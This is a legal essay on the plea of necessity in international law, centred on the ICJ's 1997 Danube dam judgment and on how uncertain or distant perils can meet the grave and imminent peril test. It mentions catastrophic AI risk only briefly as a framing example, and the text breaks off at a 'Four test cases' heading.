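# Grave and Imminent Peril: When Uncertain or Distant Catastrophe Can Excuse a Breach of International Law

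## The plea of necessity and the Danube dam dispute

A state that pleads necessity claims that it is not responsible for breaking an international obligation, because the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Governments have made similar arguments about unpaid debts, requisitioned property and seal hunting. The plea is hardest to judge when the harm is still uncertain or decades away as the state acts. The leading decision on such harm is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), which arose from Hungary's refusal to finish a system of dams on the Danube. The same test would apply to a state that broke a treaty because of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that loss of control or misuse of AI systems causes mass death or human extinction.

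### Obligation, responsibility and excuse

An international obligation is something that international law requires a state to do or not to do. Obligations come mainly from treaties and from custom, the general practice that states accept as law. The law of state responsibility applies when a state fails to meet an obligation. For example, a state that promises its neighbour half the water of a shared river has an obligation to leave that share. If it takes more, the law of state responsibility requires it to stop and to pay for the neighbour's ruined crops.

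The International Law Commission (2007), or ILC, a United Nations body of jurists that drafts statements of international law, adopted its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001, with a commentary on each article. Under these articles, a state that commits a wrongful act must end it, if it is ongoing, and make full reparation. The standard definition of reparation, given in 1928 by an earlier world court, the Permanent Court of International Justice, is that it must, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act.

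When a circumstance "precludes wrongfulness", the state has still departed from what its obligation required, but the law does not treat the departure as a wrong, so the usual consequences do not follow. The ILC lists six such circumstances: consent, self-defence, countermeasures (breaches in response to another state's breach), force majeure (an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes compliance impossible), distress (an official's breach to save lives in his or her care) and necessity. The ILC describes them as a shield against an otherwise well-founded claim. Normally the complaining state must establish responsibility, but a state that relies on one of these circumstances must justify its own conduct, partly because it is often the only one that knows all the relevant facts.

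Necessity attracts more suspicion than the other defences because the injured state may have done nothing wrong and agreed to nothing, while the state that breaks the obligation does so by choice. Germany pleaded necessity for its occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the ILC calls perhaps the classic abuse of the plea. A more sympathetic example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After other remedies had failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no state protested. Britain never offered a legal justification, so the incident's status as a precedent for necessity depends on the ILC's interpretation.

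### The conditions of Article 25

Article 25 of the 2001 Articles covers necessity. The ILC deliberately worded it in the negative, so that a state may not invoke necessity "unless" it meets certain conditions. In plain terms, the conditions are as follows.

- The state must be protecting an essential interest, whether its own, its people's or that of the international community as a whole.
- A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest.
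- Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect the interest, so a lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it is more expensive or less convenient.
- The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation must not itself exclude the plea, as certain humanitarian conventions on armed conflict do.
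- The state must not have contributed to the situation, at least not in more than an incidental or peripheral way.

Under Article 26, none of the six circumstances can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which international law allows no departure. Examples include the prohibitions of genocide, torture and aggression.

The conditions are cumulative, so a state must meet all of them. The International Court of Justice stressed in 1997 that the state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has done so, so its plea can fail even if it sincerely believed that it had no choice.

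In the Danube case the Court assessed necessity under Article 33 of the ILC's 1980 draft. Hungary and Slovakia had both accepted the draft as the right standard, and the Court held that the article's basic conditions also reflect customary international law, which binds states generally. The 2001 version, Article 25, is similar, though the draft uses "only means" instead of "only way" and deals with peremptory norms in the same article. More substantially, draft Article 33 covered an essential interest "of the State" and weighed against it only the essential interests of the state on the other side. The 2001 text drops the words "of the State" and adds the international community to the interests that the breach must not seriously impair. If a danger would fall on many countries at once, a state may therefore plead an interest it shares with the rest of the world, but it must also take account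 of the damage its breach would do to the international community.

### What a successful plea achieves

The Court explained that even a well-founded plea of necessity would only have relieved Hungary of responsibility for its conduct. It would not have meant that Hungary had complied with the treaty or that the treaty had ceased to bind it. The treaty may lie "dormant" while the necessity lasts, but it continues to exist, and the duty to perform it revives as soon as the necessity ends. If the danger recedes gradually, the ILC expects the state to resume performance gradually too. To end a treaty permanently, a state must find a ground in the law of treaties, such as a material breach by the other party.

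A state that relies on necessity may also have to compensate others for material loss. Article 27 leaves this question open, and the ILC does not try to specify when compensation is due. The ILC raises the matter because, without compensation, a state could protect its own interests at the expense of another that had done nothing to cause the problem. Hungary accepted before the Court that necessity would not relieve it of the duty to compensate its treaty partner. Even if its plea had succeeded, therefore, the treaty would have remained in existence and Hungary would have owed compensation.

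### The dams and the dispute

Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed the treaty on 16 September 1977. They agreed to build and operate a "single and indivisible" system of dams and locks on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest, sharing the costs and the electricity equally. The project was meant to generate power, improve navigation and protect the banks from flooding. The two governments also committed to protecting water quality and nature.

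Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, gives a useful account of the engineering, though he was counsel for Hungary in the case and acknowledges that he shares its position. Under the plan, a dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would hold the Danube in a reservoir of 60 square kilometres. A 17-kilometre canal would carry most of the water from there across Czechoslovak territory to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo, and another canal would return it to the river. The station would run in "peak mode", which meant storing the flow for 10 to 18 hours and releasing it through the turbines when demand for electricity was highest.

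Peak operation at Gabčíkovo made a second dam necessary. Releasing the stored water would send surges down the river, while closing the gates would leave too little water for shipping. The dam at Nagymaros, about 120 kilometres downstream in Hungary, would even out the water level and keep the river navigable. Its power station was much smaller, at 158 megawatts. Without peak operation at Gabčíkovo, there was little point in building Nagymaros.

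Hungary's environmental case had two main parts. One concerned the Szigetköz, a wetland of islands and river branches on the Hungarian side of the border. Under the original plan, the old bed of the Danube would have received only 50 cubic metres of water a second, or possibly 200 in the growing season; Nagy puts the average at 2 to 3 per cent of the river's flow. Hungary argued that the groundwater level would fall across most of the area and that the water's quality would eventually worsen. It also argued that the side branches would silt up and lose their connection to the main channel, and that the plants and animals of the floodplain would die out.

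The other part concerned drinking water. Budapest drew two-thirds of its supply from wells beside the river, where sediment in the bank filters the water. Hungary argued that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed downstream, lowering the river, reducing the wells' yield, and shrinking or even eliminating the filtering layer. Nagy notes that water from these wells was clean enough to need no treatment, which helps explain why the prospect of losing them caused such alarm.

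Criticism of the project began soon after the treaty was signed. Panovics's short history of the dispute traces the controversy to a 1978 official inquiry into shortcomings in the plans. In 1983 the two governments agreed, on Hungary's initiative, to slow the work down, mainly for economic reasons. In February 1989 they agreed to speed it up again. On 13 May 1989, amid intense domestic criticism and the political upheaval in central Europe, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros and ordered further studies. It extended the suspension to Dunakiliti in July. On 27 October it abandoned Nagymaros and left Dunakiliti unfinished.

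By that spring the upper part of the system was largely built, with the Dunakiliti dam 90 per cent complete and the Gabčíkovo dam 85 per cent. Nagymaros had only dykes and a coffer-dam, a temporary enclosure that keeps water off a building site. Czechoslovakia had a great deal to lose, and after negotiations failed it went ahead alone, starting work in November 1991 on "Variant C", a substitute dam upstream at Čunovo, where it controlled both banks. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. That October, Czechoslovakia dammed the river and sent 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal. Slovakia inherited the dispute when it became independent in January 1993, and later that year the two countries jointly took it to the International Court of Justice.

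Hungary defended its 1989 conduct as a response to a "state of ecological necessity". Slovakia objected that the law of treaties does not recognise necessity as a reason for suspending a treaty obligation, and it doubted that ecological danger could support the plea under the law of state responsibility either. It also accused Hungary of exaggerating the danger. Slovakia accepted that ecological problems could have arisen, but said that much could have been done to remedy them. It argued that Hungary's predictions assumed extreme operating conditions because the two governments had never settled the rules for peak operation. It added that they could have released more water into the old riverbed or built underwater weirs to feed the side branches.

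### The judgment and its aftermath

The Court rejected the plea on 25 September 1997, holding by fourteen votes to one that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and abandon the works. The Court had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concern for its natural environment related to an essential interest, so the plea depended largely on whether the peril was grave and imminent.

The Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity at both sites. It found that the dangers were not sufficiently established in 1989, since uncertainty alone could not prove a peril. Nor were they imminent, although the Court allowed that a distant peril might be if it was certain and inevitable. Hungary also had other ways to respond, such as replenishing the riverbed with gravel or treating river water for Budapest. And it had helped to bring the situation about, because it accepted the treaty with many studies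 already in hand and asked for faster work only months before stopping it. The Court did not decide whose scientific evidence was better, and did not need to decide whether Hungary's breach had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia.

Slovakia won only in part. The Court held that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to start building Variant C but not to put it into operation, and that each side owed the other compensation. It suggested that they could cancel their claims against each other. The 1977 treaty remained in force, and the two countries had to negotiate how to carry it out. But the Court did not require them to build the dam at Nagymaros, because both governments had by then effectively given up peak operation.

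As a result, nobody found out whether Hungary was right about Budapest's wells. The evidence from the Szigetköz is mixed, and it concerns a different scheme from the one Hungary feared. Nagy reports that the abrupt diversion of 1992 severely damaged local ecosystems, and quotes a 2017 study that found the floodplain forests were slowly degrading. He acknowledges that the threat to the groundwater has diminished, because the Danube became much cleaner after the collapse of socialist heavy industry and under European Union rules.

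The negotiations have not produced a settlement. Panovics writes that substantive talks between experts began only in 2005 and that the judgment is still unenforced. The two states continue to disagree over how to divide the water. During a severe shortage on the Danube in August 2026, Hungary asked for more water from Gabčíkovo, but Slovakia refused to go beyond the 400 cubic metres a second that it regards as its international commitment, according to ta3's *Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor* (2026).

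## Peril, as distinct from uncertainty and fear

A peril must exist before it can be grave or imminent. Hungary's plea had difficulty meeting this first requirement because much of its case in 1989 consisted of things that nobody yet knew. In paragraph 54 of its judgment, the International Court of Justice explained why these unknowns did not establish a peril. Manton (2016), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Necessity in International Law*, considers this explanation the closest attention any court or tribunal has given to the idea of an imminent peril.

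### The reasoning in paragraph 54

The Court observed that the word "peril" evokes the idea of risk, which distinguishes a peril from material damage. A state therefore does not have to wait for the harm to occur. The oil still in the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, for example, was a peril, while the oil already in the sea was damage. Because a harm that has not yet happened may never happen, every plea of necessity involves some doubt.

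In 1989, Hungary repeatedly cited "uncertainties" about the project's ecological impact and pressed for new studies. The Court held that these uncertainties, however serious, could not "alone" establish the objective existence of a peril. The word "alone" leaves room for a state that admits gaps in its knowledge but also has evidence of a threat.

The Court also held that mere apprehension does not establish a peril. Elsewhere in the judgment it described the growing alarm about the dams among the public and some scientists, especially in Hungary, and it did not suggest that anyone was insincere. But it required evidence about the river itself, however sincere the fear.

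Suppose people live below an old dam. If an engineer finds a widening crack in the wall, the crack is evidence of a peril, even though she cannot say when the wall will give way. If the inspection records are missing, the residents are uncertain whether the dam is safe. If they have only read about a dam that collapsed in another country, they have an apprehension. Missing records are a good reason to send an engineer, and perhaps to lower the water in the meantime, but they do not show that the dam is failing.

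The Court added that this could hardly be otherwise, because the peril must also be grave and imminent. A state can hardly show how severe or close a danger is without showing that the danger exists.

### The evidence of 1989

At Nagymaros, Hungary feared that the river above the dam would silt up and spoil the wells there, and that daily changes in the water level would harm aquatic life. The severity of the harm would depend on how much the two countries ran the system in peak mode. Under the Joint Contractual Plan, the technical document that accompanied the treaty, Gabčíkovo would run mainly in this mode, but the two governments had not yet settled the final operating rules. The Court concluded that the dangers from the reservoir were mostly long-term and, above all, uncertain.

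The rules were still negotiable later that year. The two heads of government met on 26 October 1989 without reaching agreement, and the next day Hungary decided to abandon Nagymaros. On 30 October Czechoslovakia confirmed in writing that it would sign a separate agreement to limit or exclude peak operation. It also offered 15 more months for building Nagymaros so that Hungary could study the ecology. In return, it wanted Hungary to start preparatory work on the riverbed at Dunakiliti immediately.

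The Court considered the danger to Budapest's wells, downstream of the dam, potentially more serious and more pressing because it concerned the city's drinking water. It objected instead that dredgers extracting building materials had already deepened the riverbed near Szentendre to the level the treaty required before 1980. Much of the harm Hungary feared had therefore already happened, and the Court held that it could not be a peril "arising entirely out of the project".

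For the Szigetköz, the wetland beside the upper part of the system, the Court considered a report by a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. The report was dated 23 June 1989, about a month before the government suspended work at Dunakiliti. The committee found that the project's designers and builders had never properly taken its environmental effects into account. But it also wrote that nobody could evaluate those effects, because measurements and calculations were lacking, and that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was finished. The Court found that the report showed no awareness of an "authenticated peril", even one bound to materialise in the long term.

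The next day Hungary's deputy prime minister summarised the Academy's view of Nagymaros in a letter to his Czechoslovak counterpart. He wrote that the committee considered the risk of building to the original plan unacceptable, though it could not say that the harmful effects were certain to follow. These statements are consistent, since a government may reasonably refuse a risk it cannot measure, and is free to do so if it has made no promises. But Hungary had made a promise, and to be excused from it, it had to show more than that it found the risk unacceptable.

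The committee wanted five years of measurements taken after the works were complete, so the proof that the Court required might have become available only once the damage was under way. The closest the Court came to addressing this problem was to say that Hungary could have managed the danger in the meantime. The Dunakiliti dam stood on Hungarian territory, so Hungary had some control over how much water went down the old riverbed. The treaty also allowed either country to withdraw more water than planned if it gave up a corresponding share of the electricity.

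### Four kinds of uncertainty

Manton complains that the Court dismissed Hungary's perils as uncertain without examining how uncertain they were. "Uncertain" can describe at least four situations, which do not all have the same legal effect.

People sometimes know the chance of a harm but not whether it will happen. Records might show, for instance, that one in fifty dams of a certain design fails within a decade. Such a chance can be a peril, because a peril is a kind of risk. The International Law Commission accepts in its commentary on Article 25 that a state may still be able to plead necessity when the future is somewhat uncertain. How high the chance must be is a separate question. The Court did not have to answer it in numbers, since its reasoning on necessity mentions no estimate of probability from either side.

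The Academy's committee was worse off, because it did not know the chance either. The Court's ruling on uncertainty applies most strongly here. A state that cannot tell whether a harm is likely or remote has not shown that a threat exists. Pointing out how bad the worst outcome would be does not help, because the Court expressly left open how grave Hungary's perils might have been and still found them insufficiently established.

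Disagreement among experts is more common and less damaging to a plea. The ILC writes that informed experts will often disagree about whether there is a peril and how grave it is on questions such as conservation or the safety of large structures. It does not require them to agree, but it does require the evidence to clearly establish the peril. The state is not the sole judge of its own plea, so it cannot settle the matter by choosing the experts it prefers. Manton, citing a textbook on environmental law, suggests that the scientific opinion behind a plea need not be unanimous and perhaps need not be the majority view, though the mere existence of a dissenter does not establish a risk. The Court's judgment offers little help in weighing rival experts, since the Court did not choose between the two sides' science.

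Lastly, a danger may be contingent, arising only if some further choice or event goes a particular way. The ILC states that a peril which is "merely apprehended or contingent" is not sufficient, but does not define "contingent". The word cannot cover every danger that depends on a future event, or no plea would ever succeed. The harm that Hungary feared at Nagymaros depended on Hungary building the dam. The Court rightly did not hold that against Hungary, because the treaty required it to build the dam. The weakness in Hungary's case was that the harm also depended on a later decision about how to operate the system, in which Hungary would have had a say.

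The law is less clear when the later choice belongs entirely to another party. If Czechoslovakia alone could have imposed peak operation, Hungary would have had much less reason to wait. Neither the Court's treatment of the reservoir nor the ILC's commentary on Article 25 addresses that case. The sensible course would be to assess, from the evidence, how the other party is likely to choose. A published plan to run the system in peak mode would then be relevant, even without final operating rules.

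### Who must prove the peril, and from what evidence

A state that pleads necessity must prove the peril because it is justifying its own conduct, and Manton reads this burden as covering each of the other conditions too. In practice, unresolved doubt counts against the plea, so Czechoslovakia did not have to show that the dams were safe.

This rule badly hurt Hungary's case. Manton thinks Hungary relied largely on a lack of evidence about the project's future effects, when it needed positive evidence that harm was likely. His view carries some weight because he also criticizes the Court for demanding an unrealistic degree of likelihood. He thinks Hungary would have failed even under a more reasonable standard.

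The evidence must also come from the time when the state broke its obligation. The Court required proof that a peril existed in 1989, and the ILC refers to "the evidence reasonably available at the time". This is partly a matter of fairness, because a government has to decide with the knowledge it has. If later discoveries counted, neither it nor the affected states could tell at the time whether the law excused the breach. A later finding that there was no danger therefore does not remove the excuse of a state that acted on good evidence, and a state that acted on a guess has no excuse even if it guessed correctly.

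"Reasonably available" also implies that a government cannot rely on ignorance that a modest inquiry would have removed. In a 1999 report that Manton quotes, James Crawford gave "a proper risk assessment procedure" as an example of how a state might establish a peril despite scientific uncertainty. Crawford guided the ILC's work on the 2001 articles and had earlier been one of Hungary's counsel in the Danube case. The final commentary is slightly stricter than his wording because it requires the peril to be "clearly" established. Manton doubts that this requirement suits cases where the science is uncertain.

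The Court was not perfectly consistent about dates. It counted against the alleged peril in the Szigetköz that Hungary had acknowledged that the Danube's water had generally improved over the previous 20 years. If that period is counted back from 1997, nobody in 1989 could have observed its last eight years. The Court also tended to treat 1989 as a single moment, although Hungary acted in May, July and October. The month probably made little difference, because the Academy was still asking for more studies in the summer.

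### Judge Herczegh's dissent

Judge Herczegh, the Court's Hungarian judge, cast the only vote against its finding on the suspended works. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh*, he agreed that the conditions for necessity are strict, but thought that Hungary had met all of them at Nagymaros. He defined a grave peril as a strong likelihood of harmful effects and very extensive damage. He accepted that some of the project's ecological consequences might be uncertain, but considered the erosion of the riverbed below the dam certain.

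Herczegh based his argument on sediment. A river scours material from its bed and replaces it with material from upstream. A dam holds back much of that supply, so the bed below it wears away. Herczegh took his evidence from Slovakia's own pleadings, which described how dams in Germany and Austria had reduced the sediment reaching the Slovak-Hungarian stretch of the Danube and contributed to erosion there. He reasoned that Nagymaros would have the same effect around Szentendre Island, where more than 500 wells supplied Budapest. Nobody could predict what percentage of their output the wells would lose, or whether it would take five years or ten, but he considered the loss itself certain.

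Herczegh also drew the opposite conclusion from the earlier dredging, which he saw as a preview of what the dam would do. He wrote that the dredging had seriously damaged the riverbed, and that the authorities abandoned it in 1980 after the city's water services raised the alarm. The riverbed then began to recover.

This is a serious argument, and the majority's point about dredging does not answer it. A dam can further lower a riverbed that dredgers have already lowered, and a further loss matters more to wells that have already lost some of their yield. The judgment contains better replies. In the letter of June 1989, which concerned Nagymaros specifically, the deputy prime minister wrote that the Academy's committee was not prepared to say that the harm was certain. Herczegh was more confident in 1997 than Hungary's scientists had been at the relevant time. One of the reports he relied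 on, by experts working for the European Communities, dates from 1993, although the erosion it described was older.

The majority also replied that Hungary had alternatives: gravel and water treatment. Herczegh thought the gravel unrealistic because the two branches around the island are together 1,000 metres wide and 70 kilometres long, and he expected treatment for a city of two million to be enormously expensive. But he conceded that both measures were possible in theory, and a breach must be the only means available, not just the less expensive one. On the majority's view of the alternatives, Hungary would have lost this part of the case even if it had proved the peril.

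Herczegh was more convincing when he questioned how open the choice of operating mode was. Slovakia maintained that the two countries had never agreed on peak operation and that neither could introduce it without the other. Yet Czechoslovakia had insisted that Hungary build the Nagymaros dam, whose main purpose was to make peak operation possible. The Court did not resolve this contradiction. It did observe that negotiations under way in 1989 might have led to a review of the project, which supports its view that the danger from the reservoir was still avoidable.

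He also argued that if there was no point in building the dam in 1997, as the Court accepted, Hungary should not have had to build it in 1989 either. That does not follow, because the two countries' later retreat from peak operation does not show whether a peril existed eight years earlier.

Even Herczegh, who dissented, called the state of necessity at Dunakiliti "debatable". The danger there was slow and uncertain harm to the Szigetköz wetland and the groundwater beneath it. He wanted the Court to treat Hungary's ecological worries as a mitigating factor, but accepted that they did not relieve Hungary entirely of responsibility.

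### The Szigetköz since 1992

After Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube in October 1992, scientists could begin to measure the effects that the Academy's committee had been unable to forecast. *Assessing the Long-Term Groundwater Level Dynamics in Szigetköz, Hungary* (Chappon, Madarász and Bene, 2024) compares readings from 54 wells over three periods: the four decades before the diversion, the two years after it, and 2003 to 2022. The river level in the old bed fell by two to four metres, and the Danube, which had fed the groundwater, began to drain it. Hungary had predicted this reversal in its case before the Court.

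To repair some of the damage, the two countries made an agreement in 1995 that led to the construction of a submerged weir near Dunakiliti, according to a Slovak account of the project, *English summary*. The weir raises the water so that it flows into the side branches. Chappon and colleagues found that in spring and summer, when the system supplies the most water, groundwater has risen by an average of 15 to 20 centimetres, about a fifth of what was lost to the diversion. In the central Szigetköz, over a third has been recovered. In the upper part, however, winter levels have fallen even lower than they were just after the diversion. Three decades of groundwater measurements do not support Slovakia's assurance that such remedies would largely suffice, at least with the measures taken so far.

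The effects on wildlife are harder to summarise. A Slovak monitoring summary, *V.2. Biota*, reports important changes after the plant opened, especially among riverbed animals. *The impact of the Gabčíkovo hydroelectric power barrier* (Čejka, Beracko and Matečný, 2020) states that the project destroyed or affected most of the delta's 230 square kilometres of wetlands, a description that covers both destruction and milder change.

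On the Slovak side, conditions vary greatly over short distances. *Aquatic macrophyte dynamics in the Danube Inland Delta* (Beracko, Kubalová and Matečný, 2025) describes a dried-up, wooded river arm near the new reservoir where the groundwater rose by two to four metres and left permanent standing water. Between the canal and the old riverbed, water levels fell, and the artificial floods that had briefly reconnected the side branches each year ended in 2001. The paper also cites earlier studies that found more species of aquatic plants a few years after the power plant opened. Hungary's claim that the floodplain's plants and animals would die out therefore looks too sweeping, although a gain in aquatic plants does not rule out the loss of other species.

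None of this properly tests what Hungary predicted in 1989, because the scheme it feared never went into operation. As Herczegh pointed out, Gabčíkovo runs as an ordinary run-of-the-river plant, without peak operation and without a dam at Nagymaros. According to ta3, the flow that Slovakia now regards as its obligation to the old riverbed is at least double the regular flow in the original plan. The original scheme seems likely to have done more harm to groundwater near the old riverbed, but that doesn't show it would have done more harm overall. The larger system would also have had a different reservoir, and the Slovak findings show that a reservoir can raise the groundwater around it.

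Other causes also complicate the comparison. Engineers had been altering the river long before 1992, and in the lower Szigetköz groundwater fell mainly because the riverbed was eroding. The monitoring there also cannot show what would have happened to Budapest's wells, more than 100 kilometres downstream. Even if every measurement had matched Hungary's forecasts, the plea would still have failed for lack of proof, because none of these data existed when Hungary stopped work in 1989.

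## Imminence: nearness, inevitability and the last chance to act

A state that has proved a peril must also show that the peril was imminent when it acted. "Imminent" usually means "about to happen", and lawyers often use it that way. But judges and scholars have also called a peril imminent because it was certain to happen eventually, or because time to prevent it was running out.

If the old dam with the widening crack is likely to give way tonight, the peril is near in time. If the engineer can show that it will give way in about twenty years unless somebody repairs it, the peril is distant but inevitable. If workers can seal the crack this autumn but will no longer be able to by spring, this autumn is the owner's last chance to act, no matter when the dam would collapse.

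Often a peril fits all three descriptions. In *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, Lahmann (2023) imagines malware causing sudden pressure swings in a Norwegian gas pipeline. Technicians expect the pipe to burst within hours unless someone intervenes. They trace the malware to a server near Moscow whose owner they cannot identify, and they could destroy the server remotely. This peril is imminent under any of the three meanings. The choice of meaning matters when the harm is close but doubtful, or well established but decades away.

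### Nearness in time

The International Court of Justice started from the ordinary meaning of imminence, equating it with "immediacy" or "proximity" and adding that it goes far beyond mere possibility. Schaller (2017) points out in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay on necessity in cyberspace, that the ILC's 2001 commentary on Article 25 also described an imminent peril as "proximate". He describes the usual standard as a harm that is identifiable, specific and likely to occur in the immediate future.

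Governments used similar language long before either body existed. In 1832 the Portuguese government took treaty-protected property from British subjects to supply troops who were putting down internal disturbances. Manton records that Britain's Advocate General thought Portugal could do this if, among other conditions, the necessity was "imminent and urgent". Hungry soldiers, for example, cannot wait for negotiations.

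The Russian fur seals dispute of 1893 is better known. Russia feared that hunters would exterminate a population of seals on the high seas near its territorial waters. It seized several British sealing vessels and issued a decree banning the hunt there. The Russian foreign minister wrote to the British ambassador of the "absolute necessity of immediate provisional measures", because the next hunting season was approaching.

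This precedent is ambiguous. The hunting season was near, but the extermination of the seals may not have been, since one season's hunting would not necessarily have wiped them out. Russia may have hurried because it could not undo the hunt afterwards, which is closer to a last-chance argument. The dispute also carries limited legal weight. Schaller cites the legal scholar Robert Sloane, who found no evidence that either government regarded necessity as a legal defence. Manton adds that Russia may simply have been protecting its economic interests.

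A test of nearness is useful because other states can often check whether a peril is near, but it works poorly for slow harm. Manton observes that much environmental damage is irreversible and builds up in steps that people barely notice, though the total may be catastrophic. A state that had to wait until the worst of such harm was close might have nothing left to protect.

### Inevitability

The Court then quoted the ILC's 1980 commentary, under which the peril must have been a threat to the state's interest "at the actual time". A threat can exist today even if the harm will come much later, so the Court accepted that a long-term peril "might be held" to be imminent once the state establishes, at the relevant time, that the peril is certain and inevitable, "however far off it might be".

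"Inevitable" here has to mean that the harm will occur unless someone acts. If it meant that nothing could prevent the harm, breaking a treaty would not prevent it either. How close to certain the evidence must be is a separate question.

The Court applied this idea to the Szigetköz. Hungary acknowledged that the damage it feared there would come mainly from fairly slow natural processes, whose effects were hard to assess. The Court found it difficult to see the peril as having been "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent'" in 1989. By writing "therefore", the Court made imminence follow from certainty, without mentioning time.

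The Court's reasoning about the Nagymaros reservoir is harder to reconcile with the idea that certainty can make up for distance. The Court held that even if Hungary had proved that the reservoir would "ultimately" be a grave peril to the environment, the peril would not have been imminent in 1989. On that idea, proof of the eventual harm should have counted strongly toward imminence. The most likely explanation is that the harm was not inevitable while the rules for peak operation had not been settled.

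Herczegh dissented over the evidence but seems to have accepted the test itself. He conceded that the damage at Nagymaros would not occur overnight but "after a lapse of time", and then quoted the majority's sentence about distant perils.

### Manton's criticism of the Court

Manton thinks the Court contradicted itself. It defined imminence as immediacy or proximity and, a few lines later, applied the word to a peril that might be neither immediate nor proximate. He thinks the Court effectively dropped the imminence requirement, at least for environmental perils, and asked instead how likely the harm was.

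He still finds two uses for nearness. One is as evidence of likelihood, since a state can usually show more easily that a near harm will occur than a distant one. Long-range estimates are prone to change. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and initially gave it a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They no longer consider it a threat, according to *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026).

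Nearness can also indicate that other remedies have run out. A government with years to spare can usually negotiate, order studies or build safeguards. Hungary, for example, was still negotiating with Czechoslovakia in 1989. For Manton, a distant date makes it harder for the state to show that breaking its obligation was the only way to avert the peril, but does not defeat the plea by itself.

Manton's account is clearer than the Court's and fits the Court's remark about the Szigetköz, but it may go too far. The Court said only that a distant peril "might" count as imminent, and it never had to apply the exception in a state's favour. Nor did it say that a peril close at hand must be certain. The judgment can also support a reading with two tests for imminence, in which a near peril must be well beyond a mere possibility and a distant one must be certain. Time would then still matter, because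 a distant peril would have to meet a higher standard of proof.

The two readings can lead to different results, and the Court's reasoning does not settle which is correct. Suppose a state faces one disaster that is 70 per cent likely next week and another that is 70 per cent likely in forty years, and in both cases a breach is the only remedy. Manton would have no reason to treat them differently. On the two-route reading, the first could be imminent but the second could not. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) falls between the two, describing imminence as partly about time and partly about the probability of a future event.

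Manton's two uses for nearness are also only rules of thumb. Astronomers can sometimes calculate a collision decades ahead, while doctors may not know whether a patient will survive the night. Remedies can also run out long before the harm arrives, and some lawyers have based a separate definition of imminence on that possibility.

### The last chance to prevent harm

The fullest version comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which an international group of experts set out how they think existing law applies to cyber operations. In their view, a peril is imminent when the "window of opportunity" to prevent it is about to close. In their example, a state has reliable intelligence that a non-state group will launch a severe cyber operation against one of its essential interests. They consider the peril imminent if waiting risks losing the chance to prevent the operation effectively.

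One can see why this appeals to specialists in cyber operations. Suppose a state has found the server from which a group plans to attack in a year's time. If the group is about to move to another server that the state cannot reach, the state may have only days to stop the attack.

Arimatsu and Schmitt take the same approach as the manual. They would allow a state to act, "however distant in time" the harm, if it has reliable intelligence of an operation that will seriously damage an essential interest and reasonable grounds to think that it will not have another effective opportunity to prevent the damage. Schmitt was the manual's general editor, so this is not independent support for it.

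Their conclusion does not quite follow from the Court's sentence about distant perils, though they present it as if it does. The Court asked whether the harm was certain, not whether the chance to prevent it was ending. There may still be decades in which to stop a harm that is certain, and the last chance to stop one may pass before anyone knows whether it will happen.

The condition that a breach must be the "only way" offers a better foundation. If a lawful remedy will still be available next year, a breach today is probably unnecessary. But this supports only a more modest rule, that a state should not break its obligations before it has to. It does not show that a peril is imminent whenever the chance to avert it is running out. Schmitt himself, in a passage that Schaller quotes, described the test in self-defence as combining a "very high reasonable expectation" of a future attack with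 the exhaustion of other remedies. Under that test, a last chance to act does not remove the need to show that an attack is likely.

Caroline Foster, an international lawyer whose work Schaller also discusses, has proposed something similar for the environment. She would treat a peril as imminent once a state can reasonably conclude, from all available scientific knowledge, that preventive action is necessary. Ecological damage may take decades to appear but become irreversible much sooner, so a state may need to act well before any damage is visible.

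Schaller doubts that the last-chance test is part of customary law, and governments' published positions tend to support him. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a reference page from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, reproduces statements that eight governments issued between 2019 and 2024. All eight accept, with varying degrees of caution, that necessity could apply to cyber operations, but none mentions a last chance to act.

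Their statements about timing are closer to the ordinary meaning of imminence. The Netherlands refers to an "immediate and serious threat", and France to a "serious and imminent danger". The Netherlands accepts that the damage need not have happened yet, but says it must be "imminent and objectively verifiable". Germany and the Czech Republic would let a state act before it has assessed the total damage, which relaxes what the state must know about the size of the harm but not about its timing. Norway gives the example of a state disrupting a wrongful cyber operation that uses infrastructure in a third country, so the hostile operation has already begun. Japan, Sweden and Switzerland largely restate the general conditions, though Sweden adds that necessity will rarely be available.

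These statements of legal opinion do not show what governments would do in an emergency. In 2017, Schaller knew of no state practice showing how governments invoke necessity in response to a cyber incident. For now, the last-chance test has more support among scholars than in these official positions, and a state that relied on it would be asking a court to develop the law.

The test has attracted more official support in the law of self-defence, which allows a state to use force against an armed attack. The traditional standard comes from letters that Britain and the United States exchanged in 1842 about the *Caroline*, a vessel that British forces had destroyed in a raid on American territory in 1837. Under that standard, the threat had to be instant and overwhelming, leaving "no moment for deliberation". More recently, American and Australian officials have argued that a state may strike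 when its last opportunity to prevent an attack is about to pass. Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, want the law to allow some earlier strikes, which AI systems would authorise. But they concede that the law does not generally permit pre-emption, and that a state acting long before an attack can hardly show that force was its last resort. The disagreement is particularly sharp when the other side is still building its capability. In June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iran and described the threat as imminent, although Iran had not built a nuclear weapon. Critics objected that a weapons programme is not an imminent attack. Even if the looser standard prevailed in self-defence, there would be reason to hesitate before applying it to necessity, because a state pleading necessity may harm one that has threatened nobody.

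### Four test cases

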